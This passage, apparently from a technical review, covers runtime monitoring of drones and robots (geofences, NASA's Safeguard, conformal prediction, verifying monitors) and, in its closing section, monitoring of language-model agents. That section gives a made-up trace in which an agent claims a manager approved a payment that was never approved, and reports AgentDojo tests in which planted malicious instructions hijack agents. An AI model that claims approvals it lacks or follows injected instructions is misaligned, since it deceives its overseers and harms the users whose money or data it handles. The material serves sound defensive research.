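| 0.25 | 58 | 36 | 2.31 |
| 0.50 | 129 | 3 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 | 70 | 0 | 0.68 |

The equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. In a second, more realistic simulation with slip and sensor noise, 0.5 seconds was enough, but the real robot still broke the rule three times with that setting. The researchers therefore found a safe value by trial on the hardware, though they would prefer to include the missing physics in the analysis. For a drone in unfamiliar wind, a value tuned on calm days could also be too short.

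The decision took an average of 0.03 milliseconds and at most 4.13 of the 50 milliseconds available in each control step, so computing time was not the problem.

A correct decision can also fail because the fallback starts late. Desai and colleagues simulated a surveillance drone for 104 hours, over about 1,500 kilometres of flight. In 109 cases, a fallback took over and avoided a potential failure. The drone also crashed 34 times, each time because the computer did not run the fallback soon enough after the monitor triggered the switch. Their proof assumes that each program runs on schedule, which an ordinary operating system does not guarantee. They believe that a real-time operating system would have prevented these crashes because it provides that guarantee.

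### Geofences in simulation and in flight

Some aircraft cannot brake to a hover. Schirmer tested geofence monitors for ALAADy, a DLR project on unmanned cargo aircraft that carry up to a ton. If such an aircraft crosses the fence, the monitor ends the flight, and the aircraft has to come down within a buffer zone beyond the fence. To detect a crossing, the monitor extends the latest segment of the flight path and each side of the fence into straight lines, then calculates where the path's line meets each of the others. It reports a violation if one of these points lies on the fence itself and the aircraft flew towards it and far enough to reach it.

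The simulations covered three aircraft. The gyrocopter, which cuts its engine and descends on its freely turning rotor, had a buffer of 1,200 metres. The two fixed-wing aircraft, which open a parachute, had a buffer of 400 metres. Schirmer simulated them crossing the fence on a straight course and in left and right turns, at heights of 60, 100 and 140 metres, in winds of 0 to 12.4 m/s.

Both parachute aircraft always came down well within their buffer. The gyrocopter had three times as much room but sometimes overran its buffer when it flew straight at the fence with a strong tailwind. To come down quickly, it has to enter a tight spiral, which is easier from a turn. The monitor detected the crossings correctly, but the buffer was too small because its designers had underestimated the wind.

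Schirmer suggests a larger buffer or a ban on flights in strong wind. A larger buffer is not always possible, because it reduces the area left for flying. In one planned area, buffers of 150 and 170 metres left a continuous corridor, but buffers of 150 and 250 metres split it, and the aircraft could no longer reach its destination.

The results of these simulations depend on how well they model each aircraft's fall. A geofence monitor has also run on an FPGA during a real flight. In another flight test, Schirmer's monitor checked whether a drone stayed within 10 metres of its planned path and came within 5 metres of each of ten waypoints in time. The drone stayed close to the path throughout, but it took more than the permitted 30 seconds to reach one waypoint and never came within 5 metres of the last. The monitor detected this lack of progress, which a geofence would have missed.

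NASA went further and cut the power of real drones in flight. Its Safeguard unit is separate from the autopilot and has its own position sensors. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes three nested boundaries. The outermost is the hard limit, which the drone must never cross. The unit calculates the greatest distance the drone could travel after losing power and places a second boundary that far inside the limit. It cuts the power when the drone reaches this second boundary. A third boundary, further inside, triggers a warning early enough for the autopilot to turn the drone away. Both inner boundaries move as the drone's speed changes.

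In one test, a drone flew at 8 m/s towards a forbidden zone above a road junction. It stopped and backed away when it received the warning. It tried again and backed away twice more, each time from closer to the zone because it was flying more slowly. In a second test, the researchers made the autopilot ignore the warning, as it might after a failure. Safeguard forced a landing before the drone reached the zone. In a separate series of flights across a simple boundary, they found no false alarms and no missed violations.

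*Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes the two flights that ended when a small explosive cutter severed the power cable to the motors. The researchers had planned to fly the first drone towards the boundary, but it developed a fault. It climbed unexpectedly, began an emergency landing and drifted with the wind towards the edge of the area while the safety pilot tried to regain control. Safeguard cut the power, and the drone fell inside the boundary. The second drone flew as planned and also came down inside the boundary, in a net. NASA described that drone as damaged but potentially repairable.

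The researchers used these falls to estimate the wind's effect. In a wind of 8 knots, the first drone landed about 6.1 metres further away than a simple falling-body calculation predicted. The second landed 3.1 metres further than predicted in 6 knots. Scaled to a height of 30 metres, the extra distance averages 0.57 metres per knot of wind. The strongest wind they meant to allow was 15 knots, which required 8.6 metres of extra room, and they chose 10. Two falls are little data for this estimate, and part of the extra distance came from the push of propellers that were still spinning down. But a second method, which varied wind and drag in simulation, led to the same 10 metres.

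### Warning before the violation

A fixed distance works well for a stationary fence. If the danger is another aircraft, or depends on several conditions at once, a monitor can predict the next few seconds and raise an alarm when a violation becomes likely. In *Predictive Runtime Monitoring of Autonomous Systems*, Sankaranarayanan defines the task as estimating the probability that the system's future states overlap with an unsafe set.

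The simplest way to predict a violation is to extrapolate. The monitor estimates the steering inputs from the aircraft's recent movements and calculates where they could take it. Sankaranarayanan's group tried this on 45 minutes of drone flights over Colorado, predicting 4 and 6 seconds ahead. Extrapolation works less well just before a turn. If a drone is flying towards a mountain because its destination is on the other side, the method predicts a crash, even though the drone may be about to turn.

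The group's second method therefore estimates the drone's intent, such as "reach A and avoid the mountain", from a list of possible goals. According to Sankaranarayanan, this gives much better predictions over longer periods, though it relies on simplified equations of motion and a limited range of goals. It also assumes that the drone is pursuing a goal competently, which is doubtful when a fault may have caused the alarm.

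Any such prediction can be wrong, so the monitor needs to know by how much. Conformal prediction calculates an allowance from past errors. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applies it to the margin ρ of a temporal formula. In its basic form, the method has three steps:

1. For each of n past flights, engineers subtract the actual margin from the predicted one. A positive result means that the prediction was too optimistic.
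2. They sort these errors and take the k-th smallest, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the share of misses they accept.
3. During a new flight, the monitor subtracts this error from the predicted margin. If the result is negative, it raises an alarm.

With 99 past flights and α = 5%, k is 95. Suppose the 95th smallest error is 8 metres. If the monitor predicts a margin of 20 metres, the true margin is at least 12 metres with 95% probability. If it predicts 6 metres, the guaranteed margin is −2 metres, and the fallback should take over. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) also uses a negative worst-case margin as its trigger.

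The guarantee holds however accurate the predictor is, as long as the flights are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the new flight and the 99 old ones is equally likely. The new flight's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95.

However, the 95% is an average over all flights. If 90% of flights take place in calm air and the allowance is always large enough on those, it could be too small on half of the windy flights and still reach 95% overall. An operator who flies only on windy days would then get the warning too late on half of their flights.

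New conditions remove the guarantee altogether, because the new flight no longer resembles the old ones. Researchers have tried several ways round this:

- **A larger allowance:** the two papers on margins assume a limit on how far the new conditions can differ from the old. Suppose no event's probability changes by more than 3 percentage points. Engineers can then keep 95% by aiming for 98%, which means using the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th. If the limit is 5 points, they have to aim for 100%, and no finite allowance is enough.
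- **New data:** Rahaman (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, uses a generative model to produce data for the changed surroundings, and adds an allowance for the difference between these data and reality. The plans stayed safe in a simulator under several kinds of change.
- **Adjustment during the run:** *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) enlarges the allowance after a miss, and enlarges it more when the miss was costly.

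The first approach gives the clearest guarantee, but someone has to specify the limit, and in an unfamiliar place nobody may be able to. The third does not need a specified limit, but it learns from mistakes, so it suits a robot that sometimes passes people too closely better than a drone whose first mistake may be a collision.

The operator can also cause the change. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that new safety margins alter how the system behaves, and therefore the data the guarantee is based on. If drones start to brake earlier near one another, past flights are no longer a reliable guide to future errors.

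### Choosing the response

The mildest response is to log the violation for later analysis. This is enough when a drone leaves its planned path but does not come near anything. A warning leaves the autopilot or operator in control, so there must be time for a stronger response if neither acts on it. Safeguard's two inner boundaries provide this time.

Restricting the system is often effective. If a monitor detects conditions outside the design, it can lower the drone's speed limit from 20 to 10 m/s. This reduces the distance needed at the boundary from 62 metres to 18.5, and the delivery can continue. The monitor can also restrict individual commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts Simplex, which switches completely, with filters that intervene gradually.

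A person can apply judgement that no fallback has, but handing over control takes time. Young and colleagues want alert times to include sending the data, displaying the alarm and the human reaction. If this adds 5 seconds, the drone at 20 m/s covers another 100 metres, so the alarm has to sound 162 metres from the boundary instead of 62. A remote pilot also depends on a working radio link. NASA's later designs therefore combine automatic fallbacks with a remote pilot. Ancel (2022) describes a system in which the onboard software chooses from a set of prepared responses and sends the monitor's findings and decisions to the remote pilot. Ancel (2024) reports flight tests in which either the software or the pilot could carry out the response.

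Stopping is usually the safest choice for a slow robot in a warehouse, but a car that stops in a fast motorway lane may cause a collision. An aircraft cannot simply stop, and a multicopter that hovers uses up its battery. Schirmer considers ending a cargo flight safe only because ALAADy's aircraft fly over unpopulated land. In NASA's second power cut, the drone was falling at about 17 m/s (60 km/h) when it reached the net, and cutting the power over a street could kill somebody.

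The right response depends partly on the reason for the alarm. Safeguard also cuts the power if one of its two satellite receivers fails or if the positions they report differ too much. This is sensible over an empty test field, because the unit can no longer reliably determine where the drone is. But tall buildings disturb satellite signals, so cutting the power between them could bring down a working drone in the middle of its permitted area. A better fallback there might be to climb slowly until reception improves, or to land using a camera if engineers have verified that the drone can find a clear spot that way.

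Different monitors may also require different responses. An aircraft with a low battery should land immediately, while one that triggers a geofence alarm over a forbidden zone should leave the zone first. Nagarajan and colleagues report that the standard requires a clear order of priority, so that the switch always receives a single instruction, but lets the designers choose the order.

Using several fallbacks can give the main controller more freedom. Jäger and colleagues gave their robot a slow fallback that could recover from larger deviations and a fast one that returned to the path sooner. In the ideal simulation, the main controller strayed 0.44 metres on average before a takeover with both fallbacks, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when each was used alone. The gain was small, and all three violations at a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds occurred when both were used.

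A fallback is also designed for particular conditions. Desai and colleagues built theirs for a windless city where every obstacle was stationary and mapped. A drone that returned home along a mapped route could still hit a newly raised crane. Engineers who expect unfamiliar contexts should therefore prefer fallbacks that need little knowledge of the surroundings, such as slowing down early, even if the drone then completes fewer deliveries.

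### Needless takeovers and the return of control

Frequent takeovers by the safe controller slow a system down. On one test route, Desai and colleagues' drone took 10 seconds with the untrusted controller alone, 24 seconds with the safe controller alone, and 14 seconds when the monitor switched between them. The untrusted controller could cause collisions when used alone. The time saved by switching depends on returning control to the untrusted controller once the danger has passed. In the long simulation, the untrusted controllers were in control more than 96% of the time.

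If the planner got control back at the same line where the monitor took it away, the system would switch back and forth. For example, if the geofence fallback takes over 62 metres from the boundary and hands control back at 63, the planner may steer outwards again and trigger another takeover within a second. This switching, called chattering, wears out motors and makes the flight jerky. Desai and colleagues therefore return control only in a smaller, safer region, from which no command could take the drone out of the safe area within 2Δ. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead keeps the fallback in charge for a minimum time, so that the robot can settle.

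Jäger and colleagues replaced the fixed wait with a check of the robot's position and heading, which returned control as soon as both were close enough to the path. Making this threshold stricter or looser made no systematic difference in simulation. The fallback once took over needlessly, for a single control step, because the navigation software had recalculated the path and made its curvature appear to jump. This did almost no harm, but the same false alarm would have destroyed a drone whose only response was to cut its motor cable. Engineers should therefore reserve irreversible responses for violations that no gentler response can handle.

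Reaching a safe position is also not enough if the cause of the violation remains. In NASA's test, the drone backed away from the forbidden zone three times because its flight plan still led through it. Limiting the number of attempts, then landing or making a new plan, would end such a loop. Desai and colleagues' battery monitor orders a landing when the remaining charge, minus the most the drone could use before the next chance to react, would no longer cover the descent. It avoids such a loop by giving control back only when the battery is more than 85% full, which in practice means after somebody has recharged it.

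## Checking the monitor itself

A fallback takes over only when the monitor reports a violation. An error in the monitor can therefore leave a failing drone without help or force a healthy one to land. False alarms at least attract attention, but a monitor that misses every violation leaves the same record as a drone that never commits one. The cause can lie in five places:

| What is wrong | Example in a delivery drone | How it shows |
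|---|---|---|
| Specification | A formula calculates the battery charge used instead of the charge left | Alarms at the wrong time, or none at all |
| Generated code | The program treats a vertical speed of zero as a climb | Specification and program give different verdicts on the same log |
| Inputs | Altitude readings arrive late or twice | Alarms that disappear when engineers check the complete log |
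| Shared sensor | Dust affects the altimeter that both the flight computer and the monitor use | No alarm, because both accept the same wrong value |
| Interference | The monitor delays or blocks a command | The drone behaves differently when the monitor is off |

### Rules that hold whatever the system does

Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people who knew temporal logic to turn English requirements into formulas. One requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds, a vehicle's speed v goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. One participant wrote:

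F[0,30] (v > 100 → G[0,20] v > 100)

Every possible drive satisfies this formula, even one where the car stays parked. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment, which makes the implication true. Otherwise, the car is above 100 for all 30 seconds, so it meets the condition from the start. Replacing → with ∧ gives the intended rule.

Before building the monitor, engineers can find this kind of error by running a satisfiability checker, a program that searches for a trace satisfying a formula, on both φ and ¬φ. If no trace satisfies φ, every flight would violate the rule, and if no trace satisfies ¬φ, no flight could violate it. In *Satisfiability checking for Mission-time LTL (MLTL)*, Li, Vardi and Rozier worked on such checks for MLTL, which had no complete checker. Engineers should also check all their rules together, since rules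 that are each satisfiable can contradict each other, as the two irrigation requirements discussed earlier do.

Dokhanchi and colleagues' program then looks for parts of a formula that have no effect. In F[0,10] (speed > 100 ∨ F[0,10] speed > 80), the first comparison is superfluous because any speed above 100 is also above 80. Whoever wrote it probably meant something else, so the program returns the simplified formula for the engineer to reconsider.

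A log can also satisfy a sound rule without testing it. A flight with no climb command satisfies the climb rule, however badly the drone would have responded to one. To detect this, Dokhanchi and colleagues check a second formula on the same log. For the climb rule, this formula would be G ¬climb. If it holds, the log contains no climb command, so the flight provides no evidence about climbing. An operator who reports 1,000 compliant flights should therefore also report how many contained a climb command.

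Engineers can also look at the traces that a formula accepts. The WEST tool, whose algorithm Wang and colleagues proved correct with a theorem prover, lists them as patterns. In the patterns below, each pair gives the values of *climb* and *rising* at one step, where 1 means true, 0 means false and S means either. For a shortened climb rule, climb → F[0,2] rising, four patterns cover every accepted trace:

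| Pattern | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0S, SS, SS | There is no command |
| S1, SS, SS | The drone is rising when the command arrives |
| SS, S1, SS | The drone is rising one step later |
| SS, SS, S1 | The drone is rising two steps later |

The second pattern shows the weakness described earlier, because it accepts a drone that was already rising. A satisfiability checker would not flag this, because the formula is logically sound. To catch it, somebody has to read the pattern and know that the drone should respond to the command.

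Replaying recorded faults tests a specification against real signals. For Robonaut2, a recording showed that the first specification's assumption about the encoder was wrong. Each replayed log needs a known correct verdict. Li and Rozier, in *MLTL benchmark generation via formula progression*, attribute the lack of testing for monitoring tools to a shortage of benchmarks with such verdicts. For the motor rule, a small set could include a normal landing, a false landing in the air, and a flight in which one ground sensor fails. Engineers would write down the correct verdict for each before running the monitor.

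### Errors in specifications that had passed their tests

A formula can pass all the logical checks and still calculate the wrong quantity. Schirmer's tool SpecVerifier lets engineers add assumptions and assertions to a stream specification. Assumptions describe the inputs, for instance that fuel only decreases during a flight. Assertions describe what must be true of the monitor's results when the assumptions hold. An SMT solver, which searches for values that meet logical and arithmetic conditions, looks for inputs that satisfy the assumptions but break an assertion.

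Schirmer applied SpecVerifier to ten avionics specifications that drew on interviews with DLR engineers. The people who wrote them had tested them on logs and in simulation and considered them correct. SpecVerifier found errors in four of the specifications, including a possible division by zero, and found a conflict between two responses in a fifth. According to Schirmer, the errors would have led to undetected failures.

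One specification was supposed to warn the operator when the fuel fell below 50%, 25% and 10%. It calculated the fuel level as:

(starting fuel − current fuel) / starting fuel

The formula gives the share of fuel already used. With a full tank of 100 litres, it gives 0%, so all three warnings would come at take-off. With 5 litres left, it gives 95%, so no warning would come. Schirmer had asserted that once the level falls below a threshold, it stays below. The solver found a flight in which the level rose again, which revealed the error.

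Under another specification, the monitor reported an accelerometer as frozen if six readings in a row were equal. At the start of a flight there are no earlier readings, so the monitor used zeros in their place. If the first real reading was also zero, the monitor would report a working sensor as frozen. This is unlikely, but such a false alarm could trigger an emergency response and endanger people on the ground.

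The conflict in the fifth specification concerned two obstacle sensors, which the monitor rated against each other. It signalled trust in any sensor rated at least 50%. If both were rated exactly 50%, it would signal trust in both, and a switch meant to select one would receive two instructions. Giving one sensor priority solves this.

SpecVerifier covers flights of any length by induction. It first shows that the assertions hold in the opening steps, where default values stand in for missing history. It then shows that if they have held so far, they also hold at the next step. For specifications that refer to future values, it also checks the end of the run.

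If the proof succeeds, no inputs that meet the assumptions can break an assertion. If it fails, the specification may still be correct. In one of Schirmer's examples, the monitor calculates a sum that resets to 0 whenever its previous value was at most 10, and otherwise grows by an input of at most 10. The sum starts at 0, so it stays at 0. But the tool cannot prove that the sum stays at or below 100, because the induction step allows any previous value up to 100, including 95, and adding 10 to 95 would exceed the limit. The proof would succeed if the asserted limit were 10, because every permitted previous value would then reset the sum to 0.

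The guarantee no longer applies if an assumption fails, for example when a fuel sensor shows a rising level in flight. Schirmer therefore generates monitors that check the assumptions continuously and evaluate an assertion only after one of its assumptions has failed. Compared with checking everything on logs with ten million events, this took up to 64% less time when no assumption failed and up to 34% more when every event violated the assumptions.

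### Proving that the code matches the specification

The specification must be translated into a program that runs on the drone. Copilot, a monitoring language that NASA uses for experimental drones and rovers, generates this program in C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents CopilotVerifier, which tries to prove separately for each generated program that it behaves as its specification requires.

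Their running example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures. It turns the heating on below 18 °C and off above 21 °C. The specification treats the temperatures as an endless sequence, whereas the C program has five memory slots and overwrites the oldest value at each step. CopilotVerifier shows that this makes no difference to the results:

1. At the start, the five slots contain the same values as the specification, all 19.5 °C.
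2. Whenever the slots match the specification's last five values, they still match after one more step, whatever the new reading is.
3. In every such step, both versions turn the heating on or off under the same conditions and pass on the same average.

Together these steps prove that the two versions agree however long they run. The technique is called bisimulation because each version can match every step of the other. For example, if the first reading is 38.2 °C, the average rises to 23.2 and both versions turn the heating off. The solver must prove 5 small goals for the starting values and 44 for the step. Thirty of the 44 are checks that the program never reads or writes outside its five slots.

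CopilotVerifier found several bugs in Copilot, all since fixed. In one, the generated code gave the sign of zero as 1, while the specification gave it as 0. A monitor that used the sign of the vertical speed to detect climbing would have counted a hovering drone as climbing.

Scott and colleagues built the tool in just under a year by accepting some limits. For calculations with decimal fractions, it checks only that both versions perform the same operations in the same order. It relies on the compiler Clang and examines an unoptimised version of the program, so users who optimise the final version have to trust the compiler to preserve its meaning. The tool also assumes that the functions called after an alarm, which other people write, leave the monitor's memory alone. It compares the code with the specification, not the engineers' intentions, so it would have accepted a faithful translation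 of the faulty fuel formula.

NASA's Langley Research Center has flown drones with monitors checked in this way. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes before they took place, such as a switch to autopilot without a satellite signal. Scott and colleagues supported the case for flying them with evidence on three questions:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the C code match the specification? | Proof by CopilotVerifier |
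| Are the monitor's time and memory bounded? | Randomised tests and memory measurements |
| Can the monitor crash or raise an exception? | Randomised tests |

The tests support the last two claims less strongly than a proof would, because a rare sequence of inputs could take longer to process than any tested. To check the time limit, engineers could also analyse the slowest path through the code, which is feasible because Copilot's programs contain no loops or recursion.

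### Checking drone messages without getting in the way

Some faults appear only in the messages between a drone and its ground station. MAVLink, a widely used drone protocol, defines the format of each message but does not enforce a valid order. To upload a mission, the ground station announces the number of waypoints, and the drone then requests them one by one. An issue report for the autopilot software ArduPilot revealed that a drone could accept fewer waypoints than announced and fly a mixture of old and new ones. Its movements would look normal, so a monitor of speed and altitude could miss the fault.

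*From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors* (Amorim, Gazzillo and colleagues, 2026) presents PLATUM, which turns a description of the permitted exchange into a checker written in C. All messages between the two sides pass through the checker, which acts as a proxy and forwards only those that fit the description. For example, if the drone has just requested waypoint 7, the ground station must send waypoint 7.

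Before generating code, PLATUM checks the description for ambiguous branches, loops that run without a message, dead ends and jumps to missing states. These checks cover only the description's structure. Amorim and colleagues call the resulting checkers verified, but they leave the proof that the C program accepts only permitted exchanges to future work. CopilotVerifier already provides a proof linking description and code for Copilot's programs.

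The researchers measured delay and memory while a simulated drone received a mission in 100 waypoint transactions:

| Configuration | Delay per message | Additional memory |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy without checks | 9.11 µs | 8.39 MB |
| Proxy with PLATUM | 13.33 µs | 8.39 MB |
| DATUM, the team's earlier system | 56.74 µs | about 13.7 MB |

The checker adds 4.22 microseconds to the proxy's delay. Its core takes 0.12 microseconds when idle and 3.88 when active, and its stored state needs only a few hundred bytes. The Python program used for the test takes up most of the 8.39 megabytes. The researchers ran it on a Mac mini with an M4 chip, and a drone's small flight controller would be slower.

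Comparing runs with and without the checks is a good way to measure how much any monitor interferes. However, a checker that blocks messages can do more harm by being wrong than by being slow. If its description left out a legitimate way to cancel an upload, the drone might never receive the cancellation. Engineers could first run the checker without blocking anything, then review every message it would have stopped.

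### Faulty and missing inputs

Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, distinguish four kinds of fault in the data a monitor receives: missing values, values in the wrong order, repeated values, and wrong values. Messages from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and gaps in drone telemetry have forced engineers to adjust monitors by hand. The paper develops a logic for determining which properties are immune to which faults.

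Three rules for a delivery drone show how much this varies. Assume that the monitor measures time by counting samples, and that the drone sends one message on reaching each waypoint:

| Fault | Area rule | Waypoint A before B | Climb rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost value | Missed violation | Missed violation or false alarm | Missed violation or false alarm |
| Two neighbours swapped | No effect on the final verdict | Missed violation or false alarm | Missed violation or false alarm |
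| Repeated value | No effect | No effect | False alarm |
| Wrong value | Missed violation or false alarm | Missed violation or false alarm | Missed violation or false alarm |

The area rule is robust because it applies the same check to every sample, so their order doesn't matter. A repeated sample harms the climb rule because it uses up one of the drone's 30 steps. Using the sensor's timestamp for each reading would solve that problem and let the monitor put swapped values back in order, if it waits briefly for late ones. Stale data can also cause false alarms, as with the bus listener on the research vehicle.

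Sometimes the inputs are correct but incomplete. Standard monitors treat a proposition as false if it is missing from a sample. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, show how this can produce a wrong verdict, using a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. The monitor cannot always distinguish a cut in a barrel from a rust stain. One property requires the rover, at some point, to find no cut in a barrel and move on to the next. In their example, the first barrel has a cut, but this information never reaches the monitor. A standard monitor therefore treats the barrel as intact and reports "satisfied".

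Ferrando and Malvone instead give the monitor separate propositions for "there is a cut" and "there is no cut". If neither is present, the monitor does not know. This leads to three additional verdicts:

- **Undefined:** no further observation will let the monitor decide.
- **Unknown, but never violated:** the monitor may still report "satisfied" or end up undefined.
- **Unknown, but never satisfied:** the monitor may still report "violated" or end up undefined.

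For the barrel, the new monitor reports "unknown, but never violated", so the rover has a reason to take another picture. Ferrando and Malvone prove that whenever their monitor reports "satisfied" or "violated", a monitor with full information would give the same verdict. The proof assumes that engineers have correctly specified what the monitor cannot distinguish. If a sensor reports a rust stain as a cut with high confidence, the verdict would still be wrong.

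The monitor can also use resources to get better information, for example battery power to switch on another sensor. In one example, distinguishing cuts from stains takes 2 units and distinguishing types of radiation takes 3, but the monitor can use only 3 at a time. It therefore distinguishes the types of radiation first and switches to cuts and stains two steps later, which is enough to detect that the rover has violated both parts of an either-or rule. In the reverse order, it would have missed the violation. The formula gave both choices the same score, and Ferrando and Malvone's monitor breaks such ties in favour of the larger group, here three types of radiation against a cut and a stain. It therefore chose the order without information about where the evidence would appear.

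More computing power does not help if the necessary signal is missing. As Bollig notes, a monitor typically observes only part of what a system does. If two flights produce identical observations and only one of them breaks the rule, no monitor can tell them apart.

### Sensors shared with the system

The motor rule relies on two independent sensors. If each wrongly indicates the ground on one flight in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both do so together on one flight in 100 million. But if vibration causes both to make this error at once on one flight in 100,000, joint errors are about 1,000 times more frequent, even though each sensor is as reliable as before.

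Two different models of sensor can still fail together if they share a mounting, a power supply or software. Engineers can look for such links on a test bench by introducing one fault at a time, such as vibration, a voltage drop or a bad software update. If a single fault makes the flight computer stop the motors in the air and also prevents the monitor from raising an alarm, the computer and the monitor are not independent. This test finds only the shared causes that somebody thinks to try, so field logs in which both sensors were wrong at the same moment are especially valuable.

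### How many alarms are real

Suppose a monitor checks a rule 10 times a second and raises one false alarm per 100,000 checks. That sounds rare, but an hour contains 36,000 checks, so the monitor produces 0.36 false alarms an hour, or one about every 2 hours and 47 minutes. Suppose also that real violations occur once in 1,000 hours and the monitor catches 99% of them. In 1,000 hours, it then raises 360 false alarms and 0.99 real ones on average:

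0.99 / (0.99 + 360) ≈ 0.3%

An operator who investigates every alarm would find a real violation about once in 365 alarms. Catching 100% of violations instead of 99% would hardly change this, because nearly all the alarms are false.

Tests can hide the problem because they usually contain far more faults than normal service. If engineers replay 100 six-minute flights and half of them contain a violation, the same monitor raises 49.5 real alarms and 3.6 false ones, so about 93% of its alarms are real. A test report should therefore give false alarms per hour as well as the share of alarms that were correct.

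One remedy is to raise the alarm only after several violations in a row. For three samples, the area rule becomes G F[0,2] inside, which the drone breaks only if it appears to be outside three times in a row. If false results are independent from one check to the next, the chance of k in a row is the chance of one raised to the power k. If the chance of one is 1 in 100,000, the chance of two in a row is 1 in 10 billion.

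However, the independence assumption is often wrong. A satellite signal reflected from a building may disturb the measured position for a second or more. The last column below assumes that false results are just as common overall, but each has a 50% chance of being followed by another. It counts an unbroken series as one alarm:

| Violations in a row | Added delay | Distance flown at 20 m/s | False alarms per 1,000 hours, independent | False alarms per 1,000 hours, 50% repeated |
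|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 m | 360 | 180 |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 2 m | 0.0036 | 90 |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 4 m | practically none | 45 |
| 5 | 0.4 s | 8 m | practically none | 11 |
| 10 | 0.9 s | 18 m | practically none | 0.35 |

Waiting a tenth of a second almost eliminates false alarms if errors are independent, but if errors repeat, the monitor must wait for nine violations in a row before most of its alarms are real. Engineers should therefore measure how long false results last in recorded flights before they choose how many violations in a row to require.

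Waiting can also delay real alarms by more than the table shows. If each check independently has a 1% chance of missing a real violation, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of ten consecutive checks will miss it and the count will start again.

For the geofence, engineers can compensate for the delay by allowing more stopping distance. The drone that needed 62 metres to stop before the boundary would need 80 if the monitor waited for ten violations. Engineers can't do the same for the motor rule, because a drone without lift falls about 4 metres in 0.9 seconds and keeps accelerating. For that rule, adding a second sensor that does not share the first one's faults is a better way to reduce false alarms than waiting.

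## Monitoring software agents driven by language models

The software agents discussed here are language models that act through tools. The model reads a request, writes a call to a tool, such as a database search or a bank transfer, and uses the result to choose its next step. Another program carries out the call, so a monitor placed between the two can check each action before it runs. The agent can usually wait for this check, whereas a drone that has lost lift gives a monitor less than a second to act.

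An agent's trace is a list of messages, tool calls and results. It has no sensor noise, so a monitor can tell exactly whether it contains a call to delete a file. But many intended behaviours have no measurable signal comparable to altitude, which shows whether a drone is climbing. No value in the trace shows whether a summary is honest or a piece of advice is sound.

Temporal formulas can handle rules about the order of events, such as "no payment before approval", but not rules that depend on what words mean, such as "do not mislead the customer". Checking that second kind of rule usually takes a person or another model.

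### A rule about payments

Suppose the drone operator uses an agent to pay invoices, and a manager must approve each payment first. For every invoice i and amount a, the rule is:

G (pay(i, a) → O approved(i, a))

O p, "once p", means that p was true at this step or an earlier one. The proposition pay(i, a) is true when the agent requests a payment, and approved(i, a) when the manager approves that amount for that invoice. Formulas that refer to data values in this way belong to first-order temporal logic. The last column of this made-up trace shows a stricter version of the rule:

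| Step | Event | Approved earlier? | Approved and not yet paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent writes that the manager has approved invoice 17 | | |
| 2 | Agent requests €400 for invoice 17 | block | block |
| 3 | Manager approves €400 for invoice 17 | | |
| 4 | Agent requests €400 for invoice 17 | allow | allow |
| 5 | Bank confirms the payment | | |
| 6 | Agent requests €400 for invoice 17 again | allow | block |
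| 7 | Agent requests €400 for invoice 18 | block | block |

The message at step 1 changes nothing. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) points out that a model's statement that an action is approved is not evidence of approval. The approval event must come from the manager or a system the manager uses.

Step 6 reveals a mistake in the first version, which lets one approval cover any number of identical payments. The stricter version is:

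G (pay(i, a) → (¬paid(i, a) S approved(i, a)))

Here p S q ("p since q") means that q happened at some point and p has held at every step after it. The proposition paid(i, a) becomes true when the bank confirms the payment.

The blocked request at step 2 violates the "always" formula, and no later event can reverse that verdict, so a monitor that blocks whenever the verdict is "violated" would also refuse the legitimate payment at step 4. Ferrando therefore separates attempts from completed effects. For each new request, the monitor checks only whether the condition inside G holds now. The earlier attempt stays in the log for someone to review.

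Ferrando also proves when such a monitor prevents every violation. All payments must pass through the monitor, and it must check them one at a time against the payments actually completed. It must reject every request that would break the rule, and a request must also be blocked if the monitor crashes or can't reach a verdict in time.

### What the trace has to record

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests five approval rules on recorded runs using MonPoly, an established monitor for first-order temporal logic with time limits. The rules cover deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out and changing a device's settings.

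One recorded run contains four calls: a database search, a read, a confirmation of the deletion, and the deletion itself. The monitor ignores the first two and finds an approval before the deletion, so it raises no alarm. In another run, the agent sends data out with no approval in the log, and MonPoly reports a violation.

Results on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which some of the material an agent reads contains malicious instructions, were less convincing. The rules raised an alarm in 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks, but also in 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. The user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so the recorded runs contain no approvals. The rule "no transfer without approval" therefore prohibits every transfer.

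Another rule used more of the trace, raising an alarm only if the payee had never appeared in earlier account data. On the same banking tasks, it raised alarms on 6 of 25 harmless runs, compared with 11 for the approval rule for transfers, but it detected 70.0% of successful attacks, compared with 79.2%.

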